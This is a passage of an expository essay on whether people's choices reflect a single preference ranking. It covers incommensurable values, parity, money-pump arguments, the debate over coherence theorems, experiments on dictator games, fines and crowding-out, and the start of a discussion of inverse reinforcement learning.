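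Prediction can also help to decide whether people's motives change, as Dietrich and List suppose, or whether their preferences are fixed and they only learn new facts. The 2012 paper describes a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he expects that the wine would tempt him once he was inside and he would drink it. If his preferences were fixed and he learned nothing new in the bar, he would want the same things inside as outside and would have no need to stay away. Similarly, Maya might ask her brother on Friday evening not to let her cancel, because she expects to care only about money and sleep when the alarm goes off.

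A defender of fixed preferences could say that the man wants to avoid the unpleasantness of being tempted. That may be true of some people, but such a man would stay away even if he were certain he could resist, while the man in Dietrich and List's example would then see no reason to stay away. Dietrich and List don't report any experiment that compares their theory with its rivals on predictions like these.

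If their theory predicted people's choices from new menus better than a fixed ranking could, that would be good evidence about what motivates people. It would not show that these motives are good reasons, since a model of the superstitious passenger might predict his choice of seat perfectly. It would also not strictly refute preference maximisation, because a theorist could always describe the options more finely afterwards and find a ranking that fits. But if he could find the ranking only after seeing what people chose, he would have to rely on a theory of their reasons to predict their choices.

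## Whether different values can be ranked on one scale

Redescribing the options can make a preference ranking consistent only if the person has one. Suppose Ana has to choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. She doesn't prefer either career, but she isn't indifferent between them either. Her preferences are then incomplete, so no utility function can represent them.

It is tempting to reply that having no preference either way just is indifference. The *small-improvement argument* is meant to show that it isn't.

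### The small-improvement argument

After Ana has thought hard about both careers, the law firm adds \$1,000 to the salary. She would rather have the better-paid law job than the original one, but the extra money doesn't settle whether to be a lawyer or a musician. If she had been indifferent at the start, it would have settled the matter:

$$u(\text{law} + \$1{,}000) > u(\text{law}) = u(\text{music}).$$

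She would then prefer the better-paid law job to music. She doesn't, so she was not indifferent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the argument to the 1950s, when Duncan Luce published a version about preferences and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz later used the example of the lawyer and the clarinettist to claim that neither career is more valuable than the other, and that they are not equally valuable either. Philosophers call such options *incommensurable*.

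The argument also gives observers a way to tell indifference from a gap in someone's preferences. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, gives an example of each. If you are indifferent between two pots containing ten dollar bills each, adding an eleventh bill to one pot decides the choice. If you have a gap in your preferences between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may make no difference.

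### Does Ana have a ranking she doesn't know about?

Ana may not know which career she would prefer if she understood them both. Chang (2002) answers this objection in *The Possibility of Parity* with cases in which there is little left to find out. You taste a sharp, pungent coffee and a soothing, fragrant tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. You are the authority on how drinks taste to you, so it is hard to see what fact you could be missing. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested that your memory of the coffee may have faded by the time you sip the tea, as had happened to him with whiskies. Chang replies that we can instead compare two dresses side by side.

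The dress example makes it plausible that some gaps are real, but it doesn't show that Ana's is. She has to imagine decades of work she has never done, and a summer at a law firm might end her hesitation. *A comparabilidade do íntrinseco e do superior*, a 2025 commentary from the standpoint of microeconomics, goes further and attributes the appearance of incommensurability to biases and framing effects. That may explain some cases, but a person can understand framing effects and still be unable to rank the dresses.

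Another possibility is that Ana's ranking is vague. Luke Elson discusses a similar choice between houses in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?* He wants a comfortable place to read and a short commute, but there may be no exact number of minutes he would give up for another square metre. Each exact number would produce a complete ranking of the houses. Which house comes first depends on the number, and nothing about him determines which ranking is his, just as nothing determines exactly how many hairs a man needs in order not to be bald. On this view, we can still say that one of the rankings is correct, but there is no fact about which one, so the view is little help to an economist who needs a particular utility function.

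### A fourth way to compare

Chang thinks that philosophers have overlooked a way in which two things can compare. Besides being better, worse or equally good, they can be *on a par*. She argues for this by comparing the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo:

1. Neither is more creative than the other, and they are not exactly equal, since a slightly more creative Michelangelo would still not surpass Mozart.
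2. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor, so we can compare those two.
3. We can imagine a line of sculptors from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, in which each differs from the next by a small amount in one respect.
4. Such a small difference can't turn a pair we can compare into a pair we can't.
5. So we can compare Mozart with Michelangelo, and the two must be related in some fourth way.

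In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that this argument looks like the paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, yet if you keep taking grains, eventually no heap is left. If "comparable" is as vague as "heap", the fourth step is no more trustworthy than the claim about grains. If "comparable" is precise, there may be a last sculptor whom we can compare with Mozart, and the fourth step assumes that there isn't. This seems a serious problem for the argument. But the objection doesn't challenge the first step, so it gives no reason to think that Mozart and Michelangelo are equally creative.

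According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz holds that two things are on a par when it is permissible to prefer either one to the other. Ana may then prefer music while an equally reasonable friend prefers law, and each can have a complete ranking. So people's preferences can be complete even if values are incommensurable. To show that a utility function can't represent Ana's preferences, we need evidence about her attitudes as well as about the worth of the two careers.

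### Friendship and money

Raz gives a different reason for thinking that some goods cannot be ranked. Suppose a stranger offers you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month. Most people would refuse and be indignant at the suggestion that they might accept. Raz thinks that responding this way is part of being a spouse or a friend, and that it expresses a belief that companionship and money are incomparable. In his view, people who say that money matters more to them than friends are not mistaken, but they are incapable of having friends.

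He acknowledges that many people move away from their friends for a better-paid job. He says this differs from taking cash not to see someone, because a job is part of a whole way of life, in which friendship has to compete with other things.

In *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, Chang (2001) accepts for the sake of argument that friends must refuse offers of money for their friendship, but denies that they must believe friendship and money are incomparable. Someone can surely think a friendship is worth more than a dollar and still be a friend. If friendship is incomparable with money, then money is equally incomparable with friendship, so believing this can't express any special regard for friendship. People who call a friendship "beyond compare" usually mean that it is vastly better.

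Raz replies that if friendship were simply better than money, people would be glad to buy friends, and they aren't. Chang suspects that they are reluctant only because friendship takes time and mutual concern, which nobody can buy. She imagines offering God her yacht in exchange for a shared history with a friend. A lonely person with plenty of possessions might well accept that bargain. People would also give up a toaster to save a life, so they are willing to trade ordinary goods directly for some very important ones.

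Chang's objections seem right. Raz also concedes that someone who refuses both to sell and to buy friendship chooses as if they ranked avoiding any such exchange first, having the friendship second and having the money third. He denies that this ranking captures what people actually value. But since it fits their choices, a refusal to trade is not in itself evidence of incomplete preferences, and may even express a very firm ranking.

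Elizabeth Anderson, whose theory of valuing rejects a single measure of worth, argues that two goods are incomparable if there is no good reason to compare their overall value. Nobody needs a ranking of every work of art, for instance. If someone could save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship, Anderson thinks she should ask what she owes to each, not which is worth more. Chang responds to the art example with a youth competition whose entries include doggerel and subway graffiti. The judges have a good reason to compare the two, even if the comparison would be silly elsewhere. But the competition doesn't show that the daughter needs to compare her mother's value with her friend's.

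### Swapping one's way to a loss

Incomplete preferences, like circular ones, seem to leave people open to a money pump. Suppose Ana has accepted the law job with the extra \$1,000. She doesn't prefer it to music, so she may agree to swap it for a place in an orchestra. She doesn't prefer the orchestra to the original law job either, so she may swap again:

$$\text{law} + \$1{,}000 \;\rightarrow\; \text{music} \;\rightarrow\; \text{law}.$$

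Ana now has the same law job without the \$1,000. The stamp collector preferred what she got in each trade to what she gave up, but Ana could have refused either swap without going against any preference.

Thornley proposes a rule that would protect Ana. It forbids taking any option you like less than one you have already turned down. Once Ana has turned down the better-paid law job, she can't take the worse-paid one, so she stays in the orchestra.

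The rule never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she has turned down $A$ and must now choose between $B$ and $C$. The rule forbids $B$ because she prefers $A$ to $B$. Obeying it would go against her preferences only if she also preferred $B$ to $C$. But then, by transitivity, she would prefer $A$ to $C$. She would have foreseen that turning down $A$ could only lead to something worse, and would have kept $A$.

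The researcher John Wentworth suggests the simpler rule of trading only for something you strictly prefer to what you have. This also prevents the loss, but it can make people miss a gain. If Ana starts with the original law job and could swap it for music, then swap music for the better-paid law job, Wentworth's rule rules out the first swap because she doesn't strictly prefer music to the original job. She therefore never gets the better-paid one.

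Johan Gustafsson, who defends money-pump arguments, thinks that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen. Suppose Ana and her friend Ben have the same preferences and must each choose between the orchestra and the original law job. Ana has turned down the extra \$1,000, which Ben was never offered. Gustafsson would say that if Ben may take the law job, so may Ana. Thornley's rule treats them differently because of Ana's earlier choice, which neither of them can now change.

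John Broome sees nothing odd in letting past choices affect later ones. He thinks that when Ana chose music over the better-paid law job, she also decided against any worse-paid version of it. She may change her mind later, even at a loss, if she disowns her earlier decision. Her position is puzzling only if she endorses both decisions at once. The philosopher Nien-hê Hsieh adds that careers go well only when people stick to them, so someone who keeps switching has misunderstood what makes a career worth choosing. Hsieh's point is a good reply about careers, but it doesn't help with swapping eggs and albums.

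The original money pump argument is also somewhat weaker if we can judge a whole series of choices together. In *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, Thoma (2024) considers a rule against ending up with option X if you prefer option Y to X and Y also beats everything that X beats. The stamp collector prefers having stamp A to having stamp A and 30 cents less, and stamp A beats every stamp that the poorer outcome beats. Under this rule, she must therefore stop trading before she reaches the poorer outcome, although her preferences still form a cycle. Unlike Ana, she has to refuse a trade she would prefer to make.

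### Is there a theorem?

Many writers on AI safety have claimed that "coherence theorems" prove that anyone whose choices don't maximise expected utility will sometimes follow a plan that leaves her worse off, by her own standards, than another plan she could have followed. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found none that proves this. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem states that expected utility can represent a person's preferences if and only if they satisfy four axioms, one of which is completeness. It doesn't cover what happens to people who violate the axioms. "Dutch book" arguments do show that some people will accept bets that are sure to lose them money, but these losses result from their degrees of belief, and the arguments put no limits on their preferences. The complete class theorem does concern plans that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes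 complete and transitive preferences.

One commenter replied that these are obviously theorems about coherence, since each derives a structure from principles of consistency. Thornley accepts this usage but points out that the theorems still don't prove the claim about losses. The commenter also found completeness a reasonable assumption, and asked for a realistic example of a powerful and useful AI system without it. That is a fair challenge to a prediction about future machines, but it has less force against the view that some people's preferences are incomplete, since hesitation like Ana's is ordinary.

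Another reply is that Thornley's rule may gradually make Ana behave as though her preferences were complete. Once she has given up the better-paid law job for music, she refuses the lower-paid law job, just as she would if she preferred music to it. But if she had started with a better-paid place in the orchestra and swapped it for law, she would refuse the lower-paid place in the orchestra. Her later choices depend on the order in which the offers came, so no single ranking of the careers could have predicted them.

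### Several utility functions in place of one

We can represent incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions. Ana prefers one option to another, or is indifferent, only when every function in the set gives the first option at least as high a number. Two functions are enough for her case:

| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 | 10 |
| Law with \$1,000 more | 10.1 | 10.1 |
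| Law with \$30,000 more | 13 | 13 |
| Music | 12 | 8 |

Both functions rank the law job with a \$1,000 rise above the original law job, but only one ranks the original law job above music. Both rank the law job with a \$30,000 rise above music, so a large enough rise would settle the choice.

Such a set exists for any transitive preferences, however many gaps they have, as long as each option counts as at least as good as itself. For each option $z$, let

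$$u_z(x) = 1 \text{ if } x \succeq z, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}.$$

If $x \succeq y$, then by transitivity $x$ is at least as good as everything that $y$ is at least as good as, so no function gives $x$ a lower number than $y$. Conversely, if no function gives $x$ a lower number than $y$, then $u_y(x) \geq u_y(y) = 1$, so $u_y(x) = 1$, which means that $x \succeq y$. The functions together therefore contain the same information as the partial ranking.

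A model that gives each option a range of numbers, and counts one option as better only if its whole range is higher, can fail to represent a preference for a small improvement. If music gets 8 to 12, and music with \$1,000 more gets 8.1 to 12.1, the ranges overlap, so the model doesn't rank the better-paid version higher, even though Ana prefers it. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang gives a mathematical proof that ranges of this kind can't represent parity.

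A set of functions can also guide risky choices where a partial ranking of outcomes seems to give no guidance. In an example adapted from the philosopher Caspar Hare, a coin toss will decide Ana's career, and she can choose between two deals. Under the first, she gets law if the coin lands heads and music if it lands tails, with \$1,000 extra either way. Under the second, she gets music for heads and law for tails, with nothing extra. However the coin lands, she has no preference between what the two deals would give her. Yet the first function gives the deals expected utilities of 11.1 and 11, and the second gives them 9.1 and 9, so the first deal has the higher expected utility on both. Hare thinks she should take the first deal, but philosophers remain divided.

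Incomplete preferences don't rule out preference maximisation. Sen distinguishes *optimising*, which means choosing something at least as good as every alternative, from *maximising*, which means choosing something that no alternative outranks. If Ana can have law, law with \$1,000 more, or music, nothing is optimal, but the better-paid law job and music are both maximal. Her choices may still violate the weak axiom. Offered only law and music, she might take either. If the better-paid law job is offered too, she might still take music but would no longer take the original law job. Economists who require the weak axiom would call this inconsistent, but it seems sensible.

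### What settles the choice

If Ana chooses music, her reasons explain why it was worth choosing, but not why she chose it over law. In *Incommensurability and agency*, Raz (1999) contrasts two views of such choices. On the "rationalist" view, people normally do what they think they have most reason to do. Raz favours the "classical" view, on which reasons normally leave several options open and the will selects one. In *Beyond 'Rationalism'*, Bridges (2023) explains that for Raz the will can respond to a want in a "thick" sense, an attachment that reason permits but doesn't require.

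Mere wanting therefore does play a role in choice, though a smaller one than in desire-based theories. Ana has good reasons for either career independently of what she wants, whereas the man who turns on radios has no reason to turn them on. On Raz's view, her want explains her choice but does not add to its justification.

Elson points out that this depends on Raz's claim that desires don't give reasons. If they do, as Chang argued using the example of feeling like Chinese food, Ana's attraction to music might settle her choice. But Elson doesn't expect desires to settle every choice, because they can be as imprecise as anything else. He reports that he often just picks something and sees afterwards that the other option would have satisfied his desires equally well.

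Chang also suggests that when existing reasons don't settle a choice, people can create a new one by committing themselves to an option. Someone who merely drifts into an option, as she thinks many law students do, hasn't made this commitment. Part of her evidence is that people sensibly keep deliberating after they conclude that neither option is better. Elson replies that they also do this when one option is better. He once kept searching for travel insurance after finding what seemed to be the best policy, then bought that policy anyway. The extra search made him more confident that he wasn't wasting money, which may have been worth the time. Continued deliberation is therefore weak evidence that people are creating reasons.

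Bridges questions whether the explanation is missing anything. He baked his neighbour a cake to thank him for a kindness. A bottle of wine would have done as well, but wanting to thank the neighbour fully explains why he baked the cake. A reason shows the point of an action, and other actions could have had the same point. We can still ask why he didn't buy wine, but there may be no answer.

Bridges seems right that Ana can act for a good reason without having a reason to reject law. But her reasons don't determine which career she will choose, which is what an economist trying to predict her career needs to know. If he waits until she joins the orchestra and then records that she prefers music to law, he attributes to her a comparison she may never have made.

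## What experiments on giving, fines and refused payments show

Experimenters can test whether a person has a ranking by giving her many choices and checking whether one ranking fits them all. A common tool is the *dictator game*, in which one player decides how much of a sum of money to share with a stranger who has no say. Most players give something. This rules out the idea that everyone cares only about their own money, but it doesn't show that any other kind of ranking fits their choices.

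### Putting a price on generosity

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, gave 176 economics students a series of these choices and varied the cost of giving. (GARP is the generalised axiom of revealed preference, a relative of Samuelson's weak axiom.) In each choice, a student had 40 to 100 tokens to keep or pass on. A token might be worth 3 points if she kept it and 1 point if she passed it on, or the other way round. Each point was worth 10 cents, and the experimenters carried out one of her choices, picked at random.

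Suppose a student divides 40 tokens, each worth 3 points to her if she keeps it and 1 point to the stranger if she gives it away. She keeps 5 tokens, so she gets 15 points and the stranger gets 35. In a second round the values are reversed, and she keeps 35 tokens, so she gets 35 points and the stranger gets 15. But if she had kept 12 tokens in the first round, she would have got 36 points and the stranger 28, which is more for both than they got in the second. In the second round, she could also have chosen a split that gave both of them more than they got in the first. No ranking that treats more points for either player as better can fit both choices.

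Only 18 of the 176 students broke any of the axioms, and for 15 of those 18 a very small change would have removed the inconsistency. The test was hard to pass by chance. Among simulated players who chose at random, 78 per cent broke the axioms on the eight choices most students faced, and 95 per cent did on the eleven choices in the last session.

The students had very different rankings. Forty kept everything, 25 always made the two payoffs equal, and 11 gave each token to whoever would get more for it. The others were close to one of these patterns. Andreoni and Miller estimated utility functions for these types and used them to predict behaviour in other experiments. For a prisoner's dilemma they had run earlier, the functions implied that between 6 and 22 per cent of choices would be cooperative, and 20 per cent were.

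This is good evidence that generous people can have consistent preferences. It is weaker evidence about why they are generous, since a student who always equalises payoffs might be following a rule about fair shares or might want the stranger to do well. The students were also in much the same situation each time, with money they had just received and an invitation to share it. Andreoni and Miller expected preferences to change with the rules of a game, its wording and the players' anonymity.

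### Letting people take as well as give

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), the economist John List (not Dietrich's co-author Christian List) changed the options available to dictators without changing the cost of giving. His experiment at the University of Maryland gave every player \$5 and each dictator another \$5, which she could share with the other player. Some dictators could also take money from the other player.

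| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Share who gave | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to \$5 | 24 | 71% | \$1.33 |
| Give up to \$5 or take \$1 | 46 | 35% | \$0.33 |
| Give or take up to \$5 | 50 | 10% | −\$2.48 |
| Give or take up to \$5, after both players had earned their money | 47 | 6% | −\$1.00 |

A fixed ranking of payoffs doesn't easily explain the second row. Someone who would rather give \$1 than give nothing may switch to taking \$1 once she can, but she shouldn't switch to giving nothing. If rankings were fixed, everyone who stopped giving should therefore have taken the dollar. The share of givers fell by 36 percentage points, but List's averages imply that only about a fifth of the dictators took the dollar, so some seem to have stopped giving without taking anything. That violates the weak axiom, much as the polite guest's choice does when a second apple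 appears. The evidence is indirect, though, because each dictator saw only one menu, and the first group was small.

The payoffs were the same in the last two rows, but in the last one both players had spent half an hour sorting mail for a charity. Two-thirds of the dictators in that row neither gave nor took. The dictators evidently cared how the players had got the money.

Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, also found that the option to take money could reverse people's generosity. He suspects that much of the giving is an artefact of the experiment, because players do what seems to be expected of them. List's explanation is similar. Keeping all the money looks selfish when someone in authority hands it to you and asks whether you would like to share it, but if you could also have taken the other player's money, leaving it alone already looks decent.

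Later experiments have found the effect again, though its size varies. *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out* (Abraham and Krčál, 2026) cites a 2013 replication by Alexander Cappelen and colleagues in which the share of givers fell from 74 to 34 per cent. In Abraham and Krčál's own experiment with Czech students, it fell from 64 to 42 per cent, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. When asked what they thought recipients expected, dictators who could not take money answered, on average, a gift of about 25 units of the experiment's currency, while those who could take it answered a loss of about 17. This supports List's view that the menu changes what people think others expect of them.

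When recipients could choose whether to enter the game, the share of givers fell only from 50 to 43 per cent. Abraham and Krčál suggest that this version is closer to real life, where people usually ask for help before they get it. But the difference between the two falls was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

A defender of preference maximisation can redescribe the options, as with the guest's apples. Giving nothing is the greediest choice on the first menu but not on the others, so a ranking that takes account of greed as well as money can fit all the choices, though a ranking of money alone can't. The experiments don't show whether dictators think greed is wrong or only dislike looking greedy. They also don't contradict Andreoni and Miller's finding that students chose consistently across menus of one kind.

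### Paying people to accept nuclear waste

In a study published in 1997, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community, and then whether they would accept it if the government paid every resident. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), the share who would accept fell from 50.8 to 24.6 per cent in a survey of 305 residents, and from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent in another of 206. The size of the payment, which went up to \$8,700 a person, made no difference.

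Economists call this *motivation crowding-out*, meaning that a payment or penalty weakens another motive for doing the same thing. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee thought many residents would have accepted the site as a civic duty, and that the money made accepting it look like a sale. This fits Anderson's view that people value different things in different ways, and that prices suit only some of them.

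In a 2003 paper, the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole explain such results without supposing that payment changes what people care about. Whoever makes an offer often knows more about the job than the person who has to do it, so a generous payment can suggest that the job is unpleasant or dangerous. A resident who concludes from the offer that the site is risky has changed her belief about the site, but she wants to be safe just as much as before.

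A second paper, from 2006, concerns reputation. In a simplified version of their model, accepting the site is worth

$$v + my - c + rp$$

to a resident. Here $v$ is the value she places on helping the country, $y$ is the payment, $m$ is how much she cares about money, and $c$ is the burden of living near the site. The last term is her reputation: $p$ is the probability others assign to her being public-spirited, and $r$ is how much she cares about that.

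Suppose the burden is 10 for everyone. Sixty per cent of residents are public-spirited, and they value helping at 7, a good reputation at 6 and the payment at 1. The other 40 per cent care only about the payment, which is worth 12 to them. Without a payment, only the public-spirited residents accept. Accepting therefore shows their neighbours that they are public-spirited, which earns them a good reputation, so accepting is worth 7 + 6 − 10 = 3 to them.

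Now the government offers the money, and the other residents accept because 12 is more than 10. If people come to see acceptance as a sign of greed, accepting is worth 7 + 1 − 10 = −2 to a public-spirited resident, while refusing gives her the good reputation, worth 6. She refuses, which confirms that view. Acceptance falls from 60 to 40 per cent, although nobody's values have changed.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked residents whether they thought a larger payment meant a larger risk, and few said so. Concern for reputation is harder to rule out as an explanation. The residents were talking to an interviewer, not their neighbours, but Bénabou and Tirole's model also covers self-image, since people judge their own characters by what they do. The question was also hypothetical, so we can't be sure the residents would have voted the same way. The surveys are still evidence against the simplest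 kind of utility function, which adds up an option's good features, because on that model extra money can never make an offer less attractive.

Other studies besides these two surveys have found crowding-out. In 1999 the psychologists Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined the results of 128 experiments on rewards. When people expected a prize or payment for doing an interesting task, they were less likely to carry on with it in their free time, whereas praise tended to have the opposite effect. Those experiments mostly concern enjoyment rather than civic duty. *Carbon Taxes Crowd Out Climate Concern* (Pizzo, Gravert and colleagues, 2025) reports crowding-out of a more moral motive in an experiment on consumer choices.

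### Fining parents who come late

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay behind if parents were late. The contract didn't mention any consequences for lateness. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began charging 10 shekels (about \$2.70) for each child whose parents came more than ten minutes late. Twelve weeks later they dropped the fine without explanation.

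| Average number of late pick-ups per centre each week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that fined parents in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that never did | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. The first is that parents are selfish and rational but don't know how strict the manager is. They limit their lateness in case she does something drastic, such as excluding their child. They take the fine as a sign that she is mild and that 10 shekels is the worst she will do. The second is that parents had seen the teacher as a generous person whose patience they shouldn't abuse. The fine put a price on her time, so they felt free to buy as much of it as they liked.

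The second explanation is more famous, but the first explains the final weeks more easily, because parents who have learned that the manager is lenient won't forget it when she drops the fine. For the second explanation, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity", to explain why courtesy did not return. They conclude that their data can't rule out either explanation.

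Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the study in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, fining parents at six of ten centres. Lateness again rose and stayed up after the fine ended. This time they kept records for each family, and the increase was larger among families who had often been late before. We would expect this if the fine removed a fear that had been holding those families back. It fits less well with the idea that the fine mainly corrupted parents who had been punctual out of courtesy, though the frequent latecomers may also have been holding back out of courtesy.

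Elsewhere, fines have worked as intended. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) describes how the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in 2013. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had consulted parents first and had stressed the trouble that lateness caused staff. Its fines rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and it could eventually exclude a child. The study only compares one year with the next, and the town combined these measures, so we can't tell which of them mattered. But the threat of exclusion removes the uncertainty on which Gneezy and Rustichini's first explanation depends, and stressing the trouble to staff reminded parents of a reason to be on time that the Haifa fine may have obscured.

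Fines also deter drivers. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine went up. Drivers already know that running a red light is illegal, and few would think the fine buys them permission. People answering online questions about an imaginary day-care centre said they would be late less often if there were a fine, and they showed little sign of caring less about courtesy. Their behaviour at the end of a long working day may not match their answers, but the answers don't support the idea that small fines usually backfire.

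An average can hide opposite reactions. In Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, people received money for agreeing to do a task. Anyone who then failed to do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Some had to pay the partner a fine for this, and others didn't. On average, the fine made no difference to how much work people did, but those who had scored as selfish on a separate measure did more work when there was a fine, and those who had scored as caring about others did less.

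The Haifa result is real but does not hold for all fines. A fine seems most likely to backfire when it is small, the rules were vague before, and many people were already behaving well for some other reason.

### Peace offers that money makes worse

In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues presented imaginary peace deals to about 600 Jewish settlers and more than a thousand Palestinian refugees and students. Each deal required a compromise over something that many of them held sacred, such as the land of Israel or the Palestinian refugees' right to return. Some people saw only the basic deal. For others, the researchers added a material benefit for their side, or a symbolic concession in which the other side gave up something it held sacred.

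People who had said beforehand that no benefit could ever justify the compromise became angrier and more supportive of violence when the deal included a material benefit. The symbolic concession made them less angry and less supportive of violence, although it gave them nothing material. People who were open to compromise did not react this way to the material benefit.

This resembles Raz's case of the spouse who is indignant at an offer of cash, but here the experimenters compared reactions to the same deal with and without money. If the settlers had only been holding out for a better price, adding money should have made them less angry. As in Raz's case, a ranking can still fit the refusal. The settlers could rank keeping the land first, giving it up in return for an equal sacrifice second, and selling it last.

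Bénabou and Tirole's ideas also apply here. People may take an offer of money as a sign that their opponents think they can be bought, and a painful concession as a sign that the opponents are serious about peace and likely to keep their word. A settler's neighbours may also see him as a traitor if he sells land, or he may see himself as one. The study can't separate these explanations from the settlers' own explanation that some things are not for sale. It also measured anger and support for violence, without requiring anyone to accept or refuse a real deal.

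Later research is mixed. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?* found that young Israeli Jews' support for violence depended more on their sense of justice than on what violence would achieve. *What Sustains Wars*, a review of work by Atran and others, warns that trying to buy off the most committed fighters could well backfire, though it accepts that groups also calculate costs and benefits when they compete for power.

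By contrast, *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* asked representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians to evaluate the parts of possible peace deals. Both groups rated 55 of the 256 combinations above the existing situation. The popular combinations included practical benefits such as freedom of movement, but also access to holy sites and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. Most people therefore seem able to weigh symbolic and material things together. This doesn't contradict Ginges and colleagues, because their result concerns people who rule out compromise, who may be a small part of a representative sample.

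### Separating a new reason from a new incentive

A payment can change what an act costs, what people know, how they look to others and what they count as a reason, often all at once. Kornhauser and colleagues tried to isolate the effect on reasons by changing who received the fine. People who cared about others did more of the work when the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner. Kornhauser and colleagues conclude that paying the partner had made the fine feel like a fair exchange.

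Someone with fixed altruistic preferences could react in the same way. Suppose skipping the task saves her \$5 worth of effort but adds \$8 worth to her partner's, the fine is \$2, and she values each of her partner's dollars at 40 cents. If the partner gets the fine, her net gain from skipping the task is 5 − 2 − 0.4 × (8 − 2) = 0.6, so she skips it. If the experimenter gets the fine, her net gain is 5 − 2 − 0.4 × 8 = −0.2, so she does the task. Her reasons are the same in both cases, but in the first the fine compensates her partner for part of the loss.

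This altruist's preferences can't explain the other finding, that people who cared about others did less work with a fine than without one. Without a fine, she would gain 5 − 0.4 × 8 = 1.8 by skipping the task, so a fine paid to her partner should make her less inclined to skip it. Comparing behaviour with and without a fine therefore gives better evidence that people's reasons changed than the comparison Kornhauser and colleagues designed to test this.

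A cleaner experiment would keep the size of the payment, its recipient, the audience and the available information the same. Imagine a chain of day-care centres that tells all parents in advance how much lateness will lead to a child losing her place. It then holds a public lottery to decide which centres will charge for lateness, so parents can't infer from a charge how strict a manager is. An app collects the money privately. Half of the charging centres call it a fee for extra care, and the other half a fine for keeping a teacher from going home. As *Fee vs Fine* points out, standard theories of deterrence ignore this kind of difference. If parents came late more often at the centres with a fee, neither the size of the payment nor the risk of losing a place could explain it.

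The word "fee" might still suggest to parents that the teachers don't mind staying. So the centres could tell parents, on randomly chosen afternoons, that the teacher has to be somewhere at half past four. If the fee has only changed what lateness costs or what parents believe about the staff, parents should still hurry more on those days. If the fee has replaced the teacher's time as a reason to hurry, the message will make less difference than it does at centres that charge nothing. A preference theorist could represent either result by letting the weight parents give to the teacher's time depend on whether they are paying for it, but the theorist would then be recording that the payment had changed their reasons.

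## What can be inferred about people's values from their behaviour

An experimenter can change one thing at a time, such as what a payment is called, and see how people respond, but someone building a computer system to help people often has only a record of what those people have done. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a method for inferring what people want from such a record.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen, and a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. This works well for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1, but it is hard to write a reward function for scrambling an egg. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers assume that a person is already maximising some reward, at least roughly, and look for a reward function that fits her behaviour.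 This extends revealed preference to series of choices in which each choice can affect her later options.

The method has had practical success. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps project that used 110 million trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The project improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent, and a route planner can do this without information about why someone avoids hills.

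### The Boltzmann rule

People make mistakes, so most methods don't assume that every choice is the best one. They often use the *Boltzmann rule*, which makes a person more likely to choose an option the better it is for her. With two options, $A$ and $B$, the probability that she chooses $A$ is

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\beta u(A)}}{e^{\beta u(A)} + e^{\beta u(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(u(A) - u(B))}}.$$

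The number $\beta$ is her *rationality parameter*. If it is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always takes the better option. In a series of choices, $u(A)$ includes the later rewards she can expect from choosing $A$.

Suppose Maya chooses the boat over the overtime shift on 88 Saturdays out of 100. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\beta \times \big(u(\text{boat}) - u(\text{shift})\big) = \ln\frac{0.88}{0.12} \approx 2.$$

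Her choices fix this product, but not the two numbers we multiply to get it. All of these fit equally well:

| Rationality parameter | Utility of the boat minus utility of the shift | What Maya would be like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | She likes the boat much more but chooses rather carelessly |
| 4 | 0.5 | She likes the boat slightly more and chooses carefully |
| −1 | −2 | She likes the shift more but tends to choose what she likes less |

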